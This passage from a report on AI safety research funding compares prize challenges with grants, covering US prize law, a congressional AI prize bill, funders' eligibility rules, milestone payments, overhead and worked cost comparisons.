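Even these rules allow a judge to assess a former student's entry or a rival's theory. In a small field it would be hard to forbid this. If each of five judges has worked closely with a tenth of the likely entrants, and their contacts overlap only as much as chance would predict, an entrant has a 41 per cent chance of having worked closely with at least one judge. Excluding that many entrants would ruin the contest. It is more practical for judges to declare their ties and leave the room when the panel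 discusses the affected entries.

Administrators have interests too. Brown and colleagues advise sponsors to choose a local partner with no stake in any entrant. An administrator that hopes to be hired again may also be reluctant to announce that nobody deserved to win. All six prizes that Brown and colleagues reviewed were awarded, including the Ghanaian one, whose winners had designed for a reform that never happened. The entries may have deserved those awards, but a sponsor should make sure the administrator's fee does not depend on finding a winner.

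### Legal differences between prizes and grants

US federal agencies can run prize competitions under a general law, section 3719 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, although some agencies also have separate powers. Under the general law, companies and charities may contribute to the prize money or the running costs, but agencies may not give them special treatment in return. Since 2017, the law has also let agencies hire companies to run contests. Before then, agencies could make such agreements only with non-profits.

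The law is less flexible about who can win. An individual must be a US citizen or permanent resident to receive a cash prize, and a company must be incorporated and mainly based in the United States. A British researcher with the best solution to an AI safety problem could not collect the money. Entrants must also accept the risk of most losses and, unless the agency waives this requirement, show that they could pay for damage to others.

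The government gets no rights to an invention without the entrant's written consent, though it can negotiate a licence. A sponsor that wants other people to use the results therefore has to arrange for that. One federal contest, on how poor images cause errors in computer vision, offered $240,000 in prize money, and winners could earn another $12,000 by making their data public.

The head of a U.S. federal agency must approve any competition that awards more than $1 million, and the agency must give Congress 30 days' notice before offering more than $50 million. The agency must also explain in its reports why a prize was a better choice than a grant or a contract.

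Private organisers can usually accept entrants from more countries, but they cannot pay everyone. The Center for AI Safety's terms rule out awards to teams on US terrorist lists or under sanctions, and let the sponsor check whether it may legally send money to a winner abroad. Winners must handle their own taxes and make sure their country lets them accept the prize. Checking only the winners takes less work than checking every entrant, but someone may then work for months towards a prize that the sponsor cannot lawfully pay. Organisers can reduce this risk by listing the restrictions at the start and offering to check doubtful cases early.

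Under the same terms, entrants confirm that the work is theirs, that it reveals no employer's secrets and that no contract prevents them from entering. An employee of an AI company may be unable to confirm this, even for work done at home.

In the United States, a private foundation usually needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure before it makes grants to individuals for study, travel or similar purposes. A prize for finished work generally does not need this approval if the winner can spend the money freely. A foundation can also give the money to a public charity that runs the contest. The IRS normally treats this as a grant to the charity, as long as the charity controls the choice of winners, so the foundation has a legal as well as an ethical reason to keep its own staff from deciding who wins.

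### The AI Grand Challenges Act

A bill in Congress would make the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds research through grants, responsible for large AI prizes as well. Under the plan summarised in the Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), the NSF would run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million each, and at least $10 million for a breakthrough in cancer. It would choose the problems after consulting other agencies, including DARPA, and decide how to measure success and check the results.

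Most of the subjects are uses of AI, such as health and energy, but the bill also covers problems with AI systems themselves. Booker's office mentions bias, explaining how systems reach their answers, and tracing where content came from. An unofficial summary by Congress Docket adds safety and robustness. Neither summary describes any prizes reserved for these subjects, so AI safety researchers could not count on one.

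NSF could accept money from companies for the competitions but could not consider it when choosing winners. A company could still influence the competitions by offering to pay only for problems it wants solved.

Members of Congress introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act in both chambers on 9 February 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee as S. 3809 and to the House Science Committee as H.R. 7434. Two bill trackers, LegiList's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), list no later action. In June the House Science Committee approved ten other bills, nearly all on AI. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a separate Senate bill, S. 3952, would also create federal AI prizes as part of a broader package. The last action BillTrack50 lists for that bill is a corrected printing in March.

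### Whether it is better to separate the jobs

Hiring an administrator makes most sense for work that changes little between contests, such as registration, publicity and payments. A firm that runs twenty contests a year can reuse its forms and is less likely to repeat a beginner's mistake. Few sponsors run enough contests to gain this experience. The Congressional Research Service found that only five federal agencies had full-time prize staff in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, although others spread the expertise among staff with other main jobs. The General Services Administration, which buys services for the US government, lists companies that agencies can hire for marketing, events, judging or the whole contest.

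InnoCentive, which sells challenge services, has argued that governments should outsource more of this work to private firms. It stands to gain from that, but its point about experience is reasonable. A contract can also make responsibilities clearer, because the sponsor can set deadlines and standards and refuse to pay an administrator that misses them.

For entrants, however, two organisations can be more confusing than one. If the administrator blames the sponsor for a decision and the sponsor refers all complaints to the administrator, neither takes responsibility for it. The AI Alignment Prize avoided this problem because its funder also had the final say.

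The strongest objection to hiring contest specialists is that they may not understand the research. They could advertise widely, treat entrants fairly and pay on time, and still reward a monitor that flags programs only because they are long. Researchers are more likely to notice such a flaw, but they may have neither the time nor the wish to run a contest, as the AI Alignment Prize's organisers found. A sponsor can instead have researchers choose the problem, design the test and judge the entries, while an administrator does the rest. This takes more of the researchers' time than handing over the whole contest, but far less than running it themselves.

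Separation can also limit what the funder learns. ARC learned from its contest how newcomers approach the problem and whom it might hire. It would have missed much of this if a contractor had sent it only a list of winners. Ideas to Impact addressed this risk by paying Itad to study the prizes and publish its findings. Brown and colleagues recommend that sponsors pay for another evaluation at least a year after the awards if they want to know whether anyone has taken up the winning ideas on a larger scale.

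A funder can make the most use of what it learns from a challenge if it also gives grants. Brown and colleagues suggest using a prize to attract many people to a problem, then a research grant if the next stage would need a lot of support. An AI safety contest might end with three winners and two losing entrants whose unfinished ideas are more promising. A grant-maker that had arranged to see the entries could fund all five to continue, if the rules told entrants their work might be shared.

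A foundation with no experience of prizes can hire an organisation that has it, so needing an administrator is not by itself a reason to stay out of contests. But the foundation would still have to choose that organisation, agree on a problem and read the results. A $100,000 contest might take as much of its staff's time as a $3 million grant, and for a foundation with plenty of money and few staff, that time could matter more than the cost of the prize.

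## Why some funders decline to support prize challenges

The funding calls and detailed guidance for the AI safety research programmes below do not list prize challenges among their exclusions. Some of these programmes are still effectively closed to contest organisers, because a rule written for research budgets can exclude prize money without mentioning it. An organiser excluded by such a rule can try another of the funder's programmes, whereas an explicit refusal would apply to all of them.

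### Refusals, rules and silence

The Alignment Project, a £15 million fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with other governments, charities and companies, has the clearest rule. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists the costs the fund typically covers: staff, materials and minor equipment, licences and computing, travel, and some overheads. Applicants must treat any cost that does not fit an eligible category as ineligible. Prize money for people outside the funded project fits none of these categories, so the rule appears to exclude it, although the examples of ineligible costs, which include lobbying and staff training, do not mention prizes.

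An organiser might still ask the Alignment Project to pay researchers to build a contest's test, and ask another sponsor for the prize money. AISI allows co-funding if applicants declare it. The institute has also sponsored Gray Swan's red-teaming contests, so the rule is not evidence that it objects to prizes in general.

The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023 to support independent research, has a rule with a similar effect. Its *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on AI and cybersecurity, limits eligibility to technical research projects that last a year or less. A contest that pays other people to do research is hard to present as a research project, though an organiser could try if, for example, the entries would form a useful collection of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund, plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped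 research projects", according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

Other funders don't state whether they would support prize challenges. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research lists five types of grant, from computing costs to the founding of new institutes, and is open to others. Schmidt Sciences doesn't mention prizes in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI. It also manages the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call with four other funders. That call's long list of questions and answers covers equipment, postdocs and payments to partner institutions, but not prizes. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) excludes some topics, such as general alignment research, but doesn't exclude any form of project.

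Schmidt Sciences paid for the SafeBench prizes, and Foresight has its own computer security prize, so this silence does not mean refusal to support prizes.

Open Philanthropy has supported prizes and bounties. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance gives "AI cybersecurity bug bounties" as an example of work it could fund, although it warns that projects outside its main categories are less likely to succeed. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Inverse Scaling Prize*. That was about a fifth of the $250,000 the contest offered. Open Philanthropy has also run its own contests, including one on its AI worldview and an earlier one for new causes to fund. *Cause Exploration Prizes* (Smith, 2022) reports that the earlier contest drew more than 150 good-faith submissions.

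A funder may also end one prize and still support prizes in general. Paul Christiano paid for the AI Alignment Prize, which closed after four rounds, and then founded the organisation that spent $274,000 on the contest about eliciting latent knowledge.

| Funder or programme | Position on prize challenges | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | Apparent exclusion by eligibility rule | A purse fits no listed category of cost |
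| AI Safety Fund | Probable exclusion by eligibility rule | It funds technical research projects |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | Silence | It lists types of grant but is open to others |
| Open Philanthropy, AI governance call | Open to bounties | It names them as an example |
| Schmidt Sciences | Silence in its research call | It has paid for prizes elsewhere |
| Foresight Institute | Silence in its grant programme | It has a separate prize |
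| AI Alignment Prize | Ended its own prize | Its funder later backed a larger contest |

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small AI safety grants, is shutting down. Organisers who hoped for its support will have to ask its planned successor instead.

### What the calls select for

A grant-maker has to choose between plans, so it favours applicants who can say what they will do and show that they have done similar work. The AI Safety Fund asked for a timeline with clear milestones and considered each team's degrees, publications and earlier projects. Applicants without a track record could compete if their project was especially well planned, preferably with expert advisers.

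The AI Safety Fund expected to give $350,000 to $600,000 per project in its cybersecurity and biosecurity calls. Its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents set a limit of $500,000. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients from these calls, who had together received more than $5 million.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires a proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to have a team that is likely to deliver it. The lead applicant must also have an employment contract with the host organisation, which rules out most PhD students as lead applicants, although AISI may match independent researchers with a host.

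These criteria work well for research that people can plan, such as an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. They work less well when nobody knows which method will succeed, or when the best person for the job has no publications or employer.

Grant-makers have other ways to reach such people. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) describes a programme to protect society and infrastructure from risks created by AI. AISI called it a "competition" and said it would "crowdsource ideas", but it awarded grants of up to £200,000 based on proposals. It hoped to find groups it had overlooked, and said it might use a partial lottery to choose which applications reached the expert panel. A lottery gives a chance to some applicants whom reviewers would have wrongly rejected, though it does not help someone who could solve the problem but cannot write a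 convincing proposal. The project lead also had to work for an eligible organisation.

AISI also planned two phases of funding. It would make small exploratory grants first, then use the results to help decide what to fund in the second phase. This approach gives the funder some of the information it would get from a contest and pays researchers in both phases.

### Payment by milestone

Some grants also make payment depend on progress. The Alignment Project, like AISI's Challenge Fund, normally pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports. It makes a single payment in advance only in exceptional cases. If a team cannot finish and has no good reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Foresight Institute usually pays in one lump sum but may split large multi-year grants into instalments that depend on milestones. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation,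 Schmidt Sciences funds long projects one year at a time and does not promise the next year's payment.

Payment in arrears moves some risk to the researchers, but much less than a prize does. If a year-long project costs £20,000 a month and the funder pays for each month's work a month later, the host organisation is never owed more than £40,000. A team doing the same work for a prize would have spent £240,000 by the end and would be owed nothing unless it won.

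If the team finds after six months that its method can't work, the funder and the team can also agree to end the project, which saves most of the remaining £120,000. With a lump-sum grant, the funder has less control because it would have to recover money it had already paid.

Researchers can meet a milestone without solving the problem, by running the experiments they promised even if those experiments fail. Funders often want this from research, since a well-documented failure can save others from repeating it. Schmidt Sciences marks down proposals that do not explain what people would learn if the project failed. Milestones can also be too easy, because applicants usually propose them. They therefore help a funder check that a team is working, but are less useful for judging whether the work is valuable.

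Milestone payments can make hiring harder. Some universities will not advertise a research job until they have secured several years of salary. Schmidt Sciences makes an exception to its payment rule for these universities and pays several years in advance, because otherwise the research could not start.

### Salaries and computing time come first

None of these funders gives a reason for avoiding prizes, so this section draws possible reasons from commentators, earlier contests, and what funders say about research in general.

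One argument is that researchers need salaries and computers before they can produce anything. Funders clearly think many lack these. Open Philanthropy offers to pay for salaries, cloud computing and access to AI companies' models, while Schmidt Sciences also offers its own computing resources and help from software engineers. A prize will not enable good researchers to start if they have no savings and no employer willing to support them.

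A sponsor can address this by paying part of the money in advance, as DARPA did. Some advocates of prizes also expect investors to fund promising teams in return for a share of the winnings. That is plausible only for very large purses. If ten equally good teams compete for $350,000, each can expect to win $35,000, which would not cover a team's costs for a year even if the investor took all of it. With a purse of $100 million, each team could expect $10 million, but few funders can offer a purse that large, and investors would want very clear rules before risking their money.

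### Targets that people can exploit

Many safety goals are hard to turn into rules that a stranger could check. Delaney, a commentator who supports some AI safety prizes, warns that people will exploit a large prize if its winning conditions are badly chosen. Expert judges can reject entries that do this, but he points out that entrants may then try to impress the judges instead of doing good work.

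Grant-makers have a similar worry about measurements. Schmidt Sciences says it is unlikely to fund a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it claims to and stays reliable "under optimization pressure", meaning when someone is trying hard to raise the score. This standard is for research proposals, but a prize creates the same pressure. A benchmark that works well as a research tool may become unreliable when a $350,000 prize depends on the score.

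This is a good reason to refuse a contest for a general solution to alignment, but not to refuse all contests. Organisers can test reported software flaws, for example, so the objection is weak for contests to find them.

Some advocates reply that funders have not tried hard enough to define their goals. They suggest spending a few million dollars on safety researchers, lawyers and economists, who would choose the targets and write the rules before anyone committed billions. That would be a reasonable precaution for a billion-dollar fund, but it would cost several times as much as a $350,000 prize.

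### Not knowing who is doing the work

A grant-maker can vet applicants before they start work. Foresight asks applicants about criminal proceedings and bankruptcy, and requires an itemised budget. The AI Safety Fund asks how a team will handle sensitive results, including unexpected discoveries. In an open contest on AI cyberattacks, hundreds of people might do dangerous work before the organisers knew who they were. Vetting the winner before paying would miss the other entrants, who may have made equally dangerous discoveries.

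Organisers can reduce the danger by supplying a closed test environment or by screening entrants, though screening means losing some outsiders. For harmless tasks, such as finding a planted trigger in a small model, a funder has much less reason to know the entrants in advance.

The funder may also object to where its money goes. A grant agreement can restrict spending to a particular project, while the winner of a cash prize can usually spend it on anything. A safety charity might therefore end up paying a company that uses the money to build more powerful AI. The charity would still have the result it wanted, which may be worth the price. If not, it should exclude such companies in the rules.

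### Overhead in contests and in grants

Several funders try to keep overheads low. Open Philanthropy limits indirect costs to 10 per cent of direct costs, and Schmidt Sciences also has a 10 per cent limit. These limits apply to costs like office rent and shared services. They do not by themselves exclude a prize challenge, because writing the rules and judging the entries are the project itself, though a funder would have to decide how to classify that work. A $500,000 challenge that spends $150,000 on administration still looks wasteful beside a 10 per cent limit.

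The comparison also leaves out the cost of choosing grantees. From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, according to its former chair in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. If each application took four hours to review at $150 an hour, reviewing them all would have cost about $527,000, or 6 per cent of the money granted, still far below the 30 per cent in the challenge. But applicants also spend time, and 615 of the applications did not lead to a grant.

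A rejected proposal usually takes much less work than a losing contest entry. Open Philanthropy suggests spending no more than an hour on a first expression of interest, but entrants in a technical contest may work for weeks. However, losing entrants may have a benchmark or defence that others can use, while rejected applicants have only a plan.

Overhead could matter more as donations grow. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that funders are looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Advocates of prizes argue that grant-makers will need many more staff to handle this money, while a sponsor can increase a prize without much extra administration. Payments and publicity may need little extra work, but a larger prize attracts more entries and disputes, and experts must still judge them. If the field is short of people who can recognise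 good research, a contest may need the same people who would otherwise choose grants.

### Work already under way

A funder that wants to prompt new research may worry that a prize will reward work already under way, as critics of the AI Alignment Prize complained.

Grants, like prizes, can pay for work that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy gives general support mainly to organisations that have already succeeded in their field, and it considers track record in its other grants. These organisations are the most likely to find money elsewhere, so a grant to one of them may replace another funder's donation rather than pay for new research.

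Neither prizes nor grants always add more new research. A contest on a neglected problem could lead to more new work than a grant to a popular institute. A grant to a student who would otherwise take a job outside AI safety could lead to more than a prize for a benchmark that several teams are already building.

### Teams that last

A grant can pay for a team to stay together and learn from its mistakes. Open Philanthropy offers start-up money for new university laboratories and general support for research institutes. AISI requires grantees in its systemic safety programme to attend regular meetings, partly to build a community of researchers. A single prize doesn't guarantee a team any income after the contest, and losing teams may disband as soon as it ends.

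The argument is weaker for short grants. The AI Safety Fund's projects last no more than a year, and even long projects funded by Schmidt Sciences can lose their funding after any year. A team with a one-year grant may spend the final months of it looking for the next one. Contests can also produce organisations that outlast them, as the DARPA vehicle races and the Google Lunar X Prize did. A team that won often enough might keep going on a series of contests with a guaranteed schedule, but a laboratory cannot plan salaries around prizes it might not win.

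Long grants are therefore the better choice for a funder that wants to build an institution. The team's survival matters less to a funder that wants a particular result and does not mind who produces it.

### Difficult or ineffective

Some advocates claim that large funders avoid prizes because running them is difficult, and that careful planning could overcome the difficulties. This view has some support. Open Philanthropy has run contests that attracted many serious entries. In *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, Wildeford (2022) doubted that prizes would work well without particular effort, but acknowledged that several were going well.

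Little evidence supports the claim about motives. None of the calls gives difficulty as a reason, and Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and AISI have all supported contests. Funders may put most of their money into research grants because they think grants are more useful, or because they receive few good contest proposals.

Prize contests are also hard to run well, which makes them more likely to fail. One advocate of prizes describes an XPRIZE contest in which the organisers changed the rules partway through and many teams left. Several finalists then met the objective criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and nobody won the grand prize. Better planning might have prevented this. But if most sponsors lack the skill or patience to plan well, a funder should base its decision on how a typical contest performs rather than on how a well-designed one could.

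### Choosing how to spend $500,000

Suppose a funder has $500,000 for one safety problem. It can give two teams $250,000 each, or hold a challenge with $350,000 in prizes and $150,000 for administration. If fixed costs were $80,000 and judging cost $300 an entry, the administration budget would be enough to judge about 230 entries.

If both grants paid only for research that would not otherwise have happened, they would add $500,000 of work. The challenge spends nothing directly on research, so to match the grants, its entrants would have to add $500,000 of work, or $1.43 for every dollar of the purse. In the standard contest model, entrants who care only about money never spend more than the purse, so the challenge would add at most $350,000 of work, even if none of it was already planned.

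Real contests can do better because people do not enter only for the money, but some of the entrants' work is not new or duplicates other entries. The table shows how much entrants must spend in total for the challenge to match the grants, allowing for the possibility that some of the grant-funded work would also have happened anyway. The figures in brackets compare that spending with the prize money.

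| Additional work from the grants | If 60% of entrants' work is new and not duplicated | If 40% is | If 20% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $833,000 (2.4 times) | $1.25 million (3.6 times) | $2.5 million (7.1 times) |
| $400,000 | $667,000 (1.9 times) | $1 million (2.9 times) | $2 million (5.7 times) |
| $250,000 | $417,000 (1.2 times) | $625,000 (1.8 times) | $1.25 million (3.6 times) |

Rethink Priorities guessed that entrants for an average large prize spend 2 to 10 times the prize money, which would be enough to match the grants in many of the table's cases. The ratio was probably lower for the contest about eliciting latent knowledge. If its entrants each worked as long as Karnofsky did, and their time was worth $75 an hour, they contributed about $246,000 to $369,000 of work, or 0.9 to 1.3 times the prize money. That would match the grants only in the table's easiest case.

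In the middle case, entrants have to spend $1 million. If each team spends $20,000, the challenge needs 50 teams, which win $7,000 each on average. Entering is worthwhile for a typical team only if it gets benefits worth another $13,000, such as publicity and experience, or if its employer is willing to bear the loss.

In the contest model, a challenge falls further short of matching grants when there is a chance that nobody qualifies, even though the funder would then keep the purse. With a 50 per cent chance of a winner, the funder's expected cost falls from $500,000 to $325,000. In the middle case, the amount entrants need to spend to match what grants would achieve with that money falls by 35 per cent, to $650,000. But entrants also know that nobody may win, and halving the chance of payment halves what a given number of them spend.

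A funder that needs one solution may care more about the chance of success than about the amount of work. If two grantees each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent. Ten contest teams with independent 7 per cent chances would have about the same chance. But if three of those teams would have worked on the problem anyway, there was already a 20 per cent chance of a solution, and the challenge adds only 32 percentage points. It would have to attract 14 new teams besides those three to match the 51 points added by funding two grantees that would not otherwise have tried.
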